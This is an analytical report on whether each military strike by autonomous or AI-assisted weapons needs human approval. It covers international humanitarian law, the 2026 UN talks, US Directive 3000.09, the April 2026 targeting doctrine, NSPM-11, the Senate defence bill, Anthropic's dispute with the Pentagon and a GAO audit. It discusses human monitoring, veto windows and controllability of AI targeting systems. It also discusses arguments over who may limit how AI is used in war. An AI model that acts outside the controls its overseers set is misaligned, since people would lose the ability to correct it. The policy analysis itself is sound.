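Long before anyone picks a target, Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. Reviewers of the drone that watched the lorry would want to know how often it confuses rocket launchers with farm vehicles in the kind of country where the army plans to fly it. The article also covers any new "means or method of warfare", and it is debatable whether software that only nominates targets is one.

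Article 57 governs the attack itself. Its main duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers call this last rule "proportionality" and the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones "distinction". The attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

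What Article 57 requires depends largely on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A second look is feasible for the lorry but not for a missile 20 seconds from a ship. Article 57 may therefore require human review of the lorry but not of the missile, although it never mentions human approval.

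The Protocol also requires attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. If they are unsure whether a house, a school or another normally civilian object is contributing to the fighting, they must presume that it is not. The Protocol does not set a percentage for how much doubt is too much. If the drone's score of 87 per cent is accurate, there is a 13 per cent chance that the tubes are pipes, and someone has to decide, the evening before or at 3.12, whether that is too much doubt to attack.

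### Duties after an attack

The duty to investigate begins with a suspicion, and nothing in the Protocol requires an army to review every strike. Under the Geneva Conventions, states must search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches (the most serious violations) and bring them before a court. A 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a wider duty to investigate all war crimes that a state's own forces allegedly committed. A civilian's death alone doesn't trigger this duty, because an attack can kill civilians lawfully, for instance when the attackers make a reasonable mistake. But an army often can't tell whether a mistake was reasonable until it looks into it, so an army that waits for evidence of a crime before investigating will miss some crimes.

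Investigators have to judge a commander by the information reasonably available when she made her decision. Suppose she attacks a lorry because a drone identified its cargo as rockets, and investigators later find fragments of plastic pipe. The fragments prove that the lorry was civilian, but not that anyone broke the law. To establish that, investigators would need to know whether she had reason to think the drone confused pipes with rockets, and whether she could have arranged for someone to check.

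Command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes by the people under them. Article 86 applies if superiors knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation, and they failed to do what they could to prevent or punish it. The rule presupposes a human subordinate. A drone can't commit a crime, and the analyst may not have committed one either, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The commander may still have breached Article 57 herself by authorising a weapon she didn't properly understand. After reports like those in Kwik's drone case, she can't plead ignorance, and neither can her superiors under Article 86.

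Article 91 makes a state that is party to a conflict liable for compensation "if the case demands" when it violates the rules, and responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The state can be liable even if nobody has identified a guilty individual, but there must have been a violation. If the strike on the lorry was a reasonable mistake, the driver's family has no claim under Article 91, and any payment is voluntary.

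### Whether each strike needs its own human decision

The argument for individual approval is that only a person can owe the duty to verify a target, so a person has to verify each one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, records provisional agreement that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The UN human rights office has also questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Proportionality is especially hard to delegate to a machine because it compares civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the rest of the battle. For example, destroying a launcher at 3.12 gains the army very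 little if its crew offered to surrender at midnight.

On the opposing view, only people owe the duties, but they don't have to perform them at the moment of firing. Commanders have long fired missiles at depots that were out of sight, with no way to recall the missiles after launch. Turkey stated a version of this view in Geneva on the last day of the expert group's talks in September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, its delegate said that the draft's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

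A commander who judges proportionality in advance has to reason from the worst case. Suppose she authorises attacks on launchers across a stretch of country for 12 hours. She doesn't know which launcher the drone will find or who will be standing next to it. Her decision covers every encounter only if the greatest civilian harm she can expect from any one of them would not be excessive even for the least valuable launcher. This requirement is often easy to meet when the targets are warships on the open sea, but it may fail over farmland, where a school bus could pass a launcher that has already fired all its rockets. She can then tighten the limits or make the drone hold fire when it detects a second vehicle, but such a condition helps only if the software can detect what it refers to.

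The two camps also differ over what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but doesn't specify how many such acts one decision can cover. If every missile is a separate attack, nobody decided upon the attack on the lorry, whereas the commander did if the whole night's mission is one attack. Britain declared on ratification that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, which favours the broader reading. Article 51 limits that reading by forbidding bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one. An authorisation to hit any launcher in an area is therefore easier to defend over empty fields than over houses.

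A commander can predict that some strikes will go wrong without knowing which ones. If one label in ten is wrong and she authorises 20 strikes, she should expect two to hit the wrong target. Defenders of advance authorisation can answer that human analysts also make mistakes and that the law requires feasible care, not perfection. That answer works only if no better check was available. If an analyst was free and could have spotted the two errors, the army skipped a feasible precaution.

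The wording of the Protocol favours the second view. No article requires approval of each strike, and "those who plan" an attack plainly include people who act well before it. But the duty to do "everything feasible" can in practice make individual approval compulsory for slow targets in places with civilians, such as the lorry and, even more clearly, a building that has been on a list for weeks.

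A veto window has a different legal role under each view. If a person must judge every target, an operator's silence isn't enough, since it doesn't show that she checked anything. If she was on the telephone when the countdown ended, nobody judged the lorry. She would have to decide on each target before letting the countdown finish, which amounts to approving each attack. If the commander's earlier decision supplies the judgement, the veto serves the separate duty to cancel an attack when the facts change. Britain declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. An operator with a working link has both, but nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that flies without one. On a literal reading, an army could therefore escape the duty by leaving the link out. The duty to choose means of attack that limit civilian harm counts against doing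 so, at least where a link was practical.

Neither view allows post-hoc review to replace any of the earlier duties. Article 57 applies to the decision to attack, so even an excellent investigation afterwards can't make up for a failure to verify the target. For those who accept advance authorisation, however, the review matters legally for the next mission, because a commander who renews the previous mission's limits without reading the findings would struggle to argue that she did everything feasible.

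### The positions of the Red Cross, Britain and NATO

The ICRC wants a treaty but does not ask for a person to approve every strike. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it asked states to keep the draft's ban on systems whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and to keep its detailed measures for human judgement and control. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people, and a rule limiting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

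The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It proposed the limit on objects because an object's status can change. A civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective because of its use, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a rocket launcher remains a military objective. The proposal would address the case of the bus, but it would give the lorry much less protection because the software misidentifies it. The ban on targeting people would not protect the driver either, because the drone attacks what it identifies as a certain type of vehicle, regardless of who is inside.

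Britain's standard, adopted in a 2022 policy, is "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, with no minimum level of involvement. Under the same policy, real-time supervision could be an inappropriate constraint when a naval force is defending itself against hypersonic missiles, so the policy already left room for weapons that fire without human approval of each attack.

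By 31 May 2026 the Financial Times had reported that British officials were considering a looser rule. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) summarised the proposal as lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. *Βρετανία* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reported that Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this did not contradict government policy. He was probably right, given how open the 2022 wording is, and Semafor's summary makes the existing rule sound stricter than it was. Both accounts describe the change as still under consideration.

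A new government has since taken office. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government had committed even more strongly to its ambitions for military AI. A month later, Overton (2026) criticised the defence ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. That failure matters more as approval becomes less strict, because an army that doesn't record civilian harm will rarely find grounds to investigate a strike.

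NATO has no rule that a human must approve each attack either. Its 2021 AI strategy committed members to six principles, among them clear human responsibility and "governability", which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A commander could satisfy both by authorising attacks in advance and being able to switch the system off. Semafor also reported that other NATO countries were debating whether to relax such ethical constraints, but this does not show that the alliance has changed its position.

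### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

Campaigners and many governments want a treaty built on meaningful human control, a phrase that a British group named after Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It usually means that a person understands each use of force and can stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so an attentive operator with a real veto could meet the standard, but a commander who authorises a drone that nobody can recall probably could not. The expert group's draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At a consultation in January 2026,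 according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that allows for neither form of control. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that holds everywhere, whereas "context-appropriate" lets a state argue that its context needs very little, much as the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does.

The measures in the draft by the GGE on LAWS resemble advance authorisation more than pre-decision review. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system can undertake by itself. They should ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so a weapon nobody can recall may still comply. They should also review a system again after any modification that significantly affects how it selects targets. This review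 requirement would not have helped in Kwik's drone case, where nobody had modified the drones and only people's knowledge of them had changed.

For the period after an attack, the draft requires states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations. It does not require anyone to review strikes that look successful.

The group adopted its final, non-binding report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with the law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability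 particularly weakens review after a strike. A state that follows the text would have to investigate a suspicious strike, but the text doesn't explicitly require a system whose decisions investigators can reconstruct.

The Washington Post also reported that American and Russian diplomats removed a provision that would have required humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, based on the same report, limits the provision to "certain" targets. The December draft contained nothing so explicit. Its closest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of a system's identification, selection and engagement functions, and a commander could do that the evening before an attack. Negotiators may have added stronger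 wording in the following months. If they did not, the deletion was still serious, but it removed a general duty of human legal assessment rather than a rule that someone must approve each target.

Later that month, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and warned that another round of discussion alone would settle nothing. Britain praised the report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

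The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has the task of producing an instrument, which it lacked before, but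 the states that weakened the September text can still block a stronger one.

### Software that only recommends targets

The December draft does not mention or cover decision-support systems, such as software that marks a lorry on an analyst's screen. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, and decision-support software can't engage a target.

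The group's Dutch chair explained the final definition to delegates a few hours before they adopted it, according to the UN transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A missile battery with manual and automatic modes would therefore seem to fall under the definition even while its crew approves each shot. He also distinguished between targets chosen by people and classes of target from which the system chooses. A commander who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen a specific group of targets. But if she authorises a drone to attack any rocket launcher in the area, the drone selects the target and therefore counts as an autonomous weapon.

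An army can stay outside this definition by keeping the software separate from the weapon and having an analyst approve two hundred suggested targets a day. She may exercise less judgement than a commander who spent an evening setting a drone's limits, yet only the drone would come under the new rules. Article 57 still applies to the strikes she approves. It requires people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a glance at a label does not meet that requirement if they had time to do more.

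Decision-support software could come up in a separate UN process on military AI in general. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on that subject in Geneva, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five against.

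## United States policy on human judgement in the use of force

The United States opposed a binding treaty at the UN, but it has had its own written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive is an order from the Department of Defense to its own staff, and the department reissued it in January 2023. It is not a law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. The directive does not require a person to decide on each use of force, and during 2026 officials, senators and one AI company have disagreed about whether that should be required.

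### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in 2023, classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but an operator can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

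The directive distinguishes between a specific group of targets and a general class of target, as the Dutch chair did at the UN. A drone sent to attack any rocket launcher in an area is an autonomous weapon under the directive because its target is a general class.

Semi-autonomous weapons may search for possible targets, identify and track them, point them out to an operator, rank the ones she has selected and choose when to fire, provided she keeps control over the decision to select each target or group. An analyst who must approve the attack on the lorry has that control. She would also seem to have it if she approved two hundred labelled boxes a night, because the definition includes no requirement about how long she must look or what she must see. Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous although they find their target only after launch. The crew selects the target, then uses tactics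 and procedures to maximise the chance that the missile's sensor detects no other target.

The definition of a supervised weapon is looser than the name suggests. Its operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. The thirty-second countdown in the case of the lorry would meet this test. So would a gun that a sailor can switch off after several rounds, even though he has no veto over what those rounds hit.

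The table applies the categories to the drone over the farmland and shows which versions need approval from senior officials in Washington before the army may use them.

| What happens when the software labels the lorry | Category | Senior approval of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only if an analyst approves | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| The drone attacks after 30 seconds unless she cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required, because the drone is hunting and not defending |
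| The drone attacks within limits set the evening before | Autonomous | Required |

The directive excludes several things, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion matters most for human review. If the program that labels the lorry is part of an armed drone, it belongs to a semi-autonomous weapon, and the department must test it as one. If the army buys the same program separately and runs it on a laptop, it is decision-support software, and the directive does not apply. The CSIS proposal to treat some targeting software as a weapon system would narrow that gap. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite, but sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

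### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". A commander can exercise this judgement before the weapon takes off.

The rule does not require human approval of every strike. If it did, no weapon could lawfully belong to the autonomous category under the department's own policy, and the pages that explain how to get such a weapon approved would have no purpose. The directive doesn't use the phrase "in the loop", although a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, according to the directive, autonomous capabilities had always had a human operator in the loop. That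 may fairly describe how American forces have used their weapons, but the directive doesn't require it.

The rule in the text that comes closest to controlling a particular attack requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. People still authorise the attack in advance, with this rule as a safeguard. The drone would have to break off the attack if the lorry drove out of the approved area, but it would not have to check with anyone whether the tubes were pipes, because its system would still register it as within its limits.

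Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the task of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. There is a good case for this flexibility. A single fixed rule would either be too strict to let a ship defend itself against a missile or so loose that it allowed almost any strike on a building that had been on a target list for weeks. The word "appropriate" lets reviewers ask for more judgement before the strike on the building than in the ship's defence. But department officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon, and the directive doesn't require them to publish their reasons. Outsiders can't tell from the wording how demanding a standard a given weapon has met.

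The directive allows the same latitude on failures. The department wants to minimise them, which it takes to mean reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It adds that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive sets no figure for the acceptable level, just as the law of war sets no figure for doubt.

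### Two approvals for each type of weapon

The directive requires senior officials to review each new type of autonomous weapon twice, rather than requiring a person to review every strike. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve the weapon. Before the forces may use it, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

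Before development, these officials verify that the design would let people exercise appropriate judgement, that the weapon would stop or request operator input when it can't keep within its limits, and that the way it selects targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Training, screens and controls must have worked with real operators, lawyers must have finished their review, and a monitoring regime must be in place.

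The people who approve the drone may do so years before it encounters the lorry, so they can't look at the lorry itself. They can ask how often the drone mistakes pipes for rockets, which the analyst at 3.12 probably doesn't know.

The officials must review a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what they approved. A drone approved for use against tanks in a desert would probably need new approval before being used against lorries among villages. This rule would be less likely to trigger a new review of Kwik's hypothetical drones, because nobody had changed them. The directive does provide for faults discovered only in use, by requiring that engineers be able to correct a weapon quickly. It does not expressly require commanders to stop using the weapon until the fault is corrected.

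Once a weapon is in service, the department's testing director decides what data to collect from it, and monitors look for changes that call for further tests. These steps audit the system, but the directive does not require anyone to examine an individual strike afterwards, even one that went wrong. It leaves that to other rules.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The department also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. The Patriot missile battery in its auto-fire mode seems to fit this category. Supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against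 equipment, such as a device that stalls an engine.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for weapons that defend crewed vehicles. A weapon defending a ship with sailors aboard qualifies only if it is intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack, but the text omits that condition for a weapon defending an uncrewed boat. The need for speed justifies automatic defence of the ship, yet a weapon defending the boat can qualify without that need, even though no lives are at stake on the defending side. The omission may be a drafting error, but it will matter more as forces replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones.

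All the exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An autonomous weapon designed to select people would need both senior reviews. But equipment can have people in it. An attacking speedboat is materiel, and the exemption does not depend on whether anyone is steering it. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people has the same limitation.

A weapon exempt from the senior reviews must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, legal review and the rule on human judgement. The deputy secretary of defence may also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who would have carried them out. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. It does not provide for waiving the requirement to design weapons to allow human judgement, but under a waiver no senior official has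 to verify that the engineers met that requirement.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Staffs use doctrine to plan and run operations. Unlike the directive, it does not clear any weapon for use. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. The text is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Public knowledge of the new edition comes from Bloomberg News, whose reporters reviewed the changes. NDTV republished their account in June.

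A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The new wording most naturally describes a veto window, with the human on the loop. The machine starts an action, and a person watches and can presumably interrupt it. The contrast with "completely autonomous systems" supports this reading, because a system would still be completely autonomous if the person monitoring it could not intervene. But the quoted words don't guarantee that she can intervene, or that she will have time to. If monitoring only means seeing on a screen what the system has done, the arrangement is at level 7 on the scale of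 automation, and any human review is post-hoc. "Actions" is also vague. It could mean strikes, or sending a surveillance drone to take a second look at a lorry, which few people would object to.

The phrase "a human initiates actions" also overstates the human role today. When an analyst approves a target that software has found, she starts the attack but not the process that brought the target to her attention.

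The directive already allowed the Pentagon, after senior review or under an exemption, to field weapons that start an attack while a person watches, so the doctrine permits nothing that was forbidden before. The doctrine matters because it will affect what staffs expect and prepare for. If planners assume that the machine will start an attack and a person will monitor it, they may provide enough analysts to watch attacks but too few to approve them beforehand. Human approval would then be hard to restore during a war.

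According to NDTV, the doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas and for compliance with the law of war. The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm. It came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but it is unclear whether it reflects lessons from that war.

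Some planned uses of AI could strengthen human review before a strike without taking decisions away from analysts. The doctrine describes using software to quickly compare data on a target from several platforms and check whether they agree. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that a program might also compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

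The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply describes the present and the chapter is about the future, so they could both be accurate. But the claim about selecting and striking is hard to reconcile with a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, unless the department doesn't count the battery's older automation as AI. The claim about human involvement also depends on which operational decisions someone classes as critical. On the day the story appeared, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, which its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. That description fits a system in which a person approves each target and, if stretched somewhat,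 one in which a person only watches.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, but that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence only where they intend. That confidence would have to come from tests, limits and audits, because nobody in that future would choose each target individually.

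### NSPM-11 and the order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review of the directive every year.

The memorandum leaves open whether the update should make the rules looser or stricter. The update must ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the administration's wider policy of speeding up adoption and removing unnecessary barriers while testing rigorously. The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It refers to "appropriate human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

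Accountability is one of the memorandum's four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and assurance. Commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command, but this sentence applies to a particular set of obligations. These forbid using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and they protect the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. A commander whose drone kills a farmer abroad is answerable under the law of war and military law, and the pillar adds little to either. The introduction praises an unbroken chain of command and accountability in general terms but contains no instruction.

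The memorandum's definition of controllability has more practical effect. It requires that people be able to monitor how an AI system runs and what results it produces, and correct it when necessary. A veto window would satisfy this definition, and so would post-hoc review if somebody monitors the outcomes and can correct the system afterwards. An army that struck every target its software nominated and corrected the software at the end of each month would arguably have a controllable system, despite the 300 wrongful strikes in the earlier example. The definition suits a logistics program, where most errors can be put right, much better than it suits lethal force.

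The memorandum also replaced an October 2024 memorandum whose associated guidance included rules for intelligence agencies. The new memorandum provided for a classified annex, so some current American policy on these questions may be secret.

No report of an updated directive had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued one anyway, since the targeting doctrine went unreported for about two months. But the department cleared the 2023 directive for public release and posted it online, so withholding a new one would be a change of practice. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules.

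On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a one-page memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The milestones she lists concern staffing, careers, legal authorities and guidance to the forces, but not the directive. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the army has ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and systems for finding targets by the 2028 financial year. Each would need both senior approvals unless it was exempt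 or received a waiver. If many such weapons arrive together, the three officials will either spend much more time on reviews or look less closely at each weapon.

### The defence bill and nuclear decisions

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so the directive offers weak protection to anyone who distrusts the Pentagon. Some senators want to put part of it into law through the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the armed forces as well as approving spending. NOTUS reported in the summer of 2026 that the Senate's version of the bill for 2027 would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons law, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with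 Congress.

The bill would use the directive's vaguest phrase without explaining it, but would apply it to planning attacks, whereas the directive applies it to designing weapons. On a plain reading, the bill would cover the separate targeting program that the directive does not cover, since staff use it to plan attacks. The reporting rule would help with review after the fact, because Congress would learn of failures from the department instead of from journalists. How much Congress would learn depends on what counts as an incident, and a burned lorry would not count if it were recorded as a rocket launcher.

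Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of these provisions, argued that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Mike Rounds said that rules in this field are hard to write because new inventions may make a policy out of date within six months. That is a reason to keep detailed technical rules out of statutes, which Congress is slow to amend. It is a much weaker objection to requiring that a person decide, because that requirement doesn't depend on which model or sensor the army uses. Horowitz was not worried about an update to the directive, but he still thought Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that a human decide on the use of force.

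The bill was not yet law in early October 2026, and National Law Review still treated its final text as unsettled. According to Vincent, the officials planning the new command were allowing on 30 November for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for it. The provisions on human judgement are therefore best treated as proposals.

The Senate's version would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon. This rule is stricter than anything in the directive, because it reserves one decision for a person and leaves no room for judgement about what is appropriate. The rule has precedents. In 2022 the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that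 decision.

The 2022 commitment was wider in one respect because it also covered the information on which a president acts. A ban on using AI to make the decision would still allow AI in the warning system. If software reports 40 incoming missiles and the president has minutes to respond, he makes the decision but, like the analyst who sees only a red box labelled "launcher", depends on the software for nearly everything he knows.

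Governments have required human approval for the use of nuclear weapons because they would rather risk a slow decision than a wrong one. No later review could undo any of the harm from a wrong decision. They have accepted this risk even though a president might have well under half an hour between a warning and the first impact, and the consequences of deciding late could be enormous. This weakens the argument that the need for speed must override human approval.

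### The dispute with Anthropic

While senators worked on a statute, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried to secure a similar limit by contract. Its tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. According to AP, the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. As of June 2026, Anthropic had sued.

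Anthropic did not object to all targeting software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for what he called "fully autonomous weapons", and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, according to the Bloomberg account in NDTV. In this report's terms, it wanted pre-decision review, at least for now. The reliability argument would weaken as the models improved, but the company might still insist on a human decision.

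The two sides disagreed as much about who should set the limit as about what it should be. There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect a government to direct the armed forces, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a power that nobody gave it and might use it in the middle of a war. The White House memorandum addresses this danger by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

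Anthropic's case depends on the word "lawful" ruling out very little. The directive permits autonomous weapons after review, and no article in the law of war requires a person to approve each strike, although Article 57 may require it in practice for slow targets. A promise to stay within the law therefore does not include the guarantee, which the contract would have contained, that a human will make the final decision.

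Even if a human is always in the loop, as the Pentagon told Bloomberg, the department could have had two reasons to refuse a contract term requiring it. It may object on principle to letting a supplier write its rules, even rules it means to follow. It may also be planning for the future described in the April doctrine, in which AI initiates actions and a contract signed today could get in the way. A contract is a poor place for a rule about killing because it binds only one supplier, the parties can change it in private, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. Those weaknesses are an argument for putting the rule in a statute, which would apply whatever model the forces used.

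### What ten AI projects told the auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", the department's name for a set of ethical principles, six tenets from a 2021 memorandum and a 2022 plan of 64 tasks. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

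Most reported at least initial steps towards applying the tenets, but some answers were less reassuring. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story on the audit carried by KJZZ, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

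The answers about risk are the least worrying, because teams are supposed to find risks before deployment, though it would be useful to know why the other four had reported none. The answers about monitoring are more troubling. The tenets encourage monitoring, the directive requires a monitoring regime before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, and NSPM-11 makes monitoring half of the definition of control. Without it, nobody can learn from a system's mistakes, which is the main benefit of post-hoc review.

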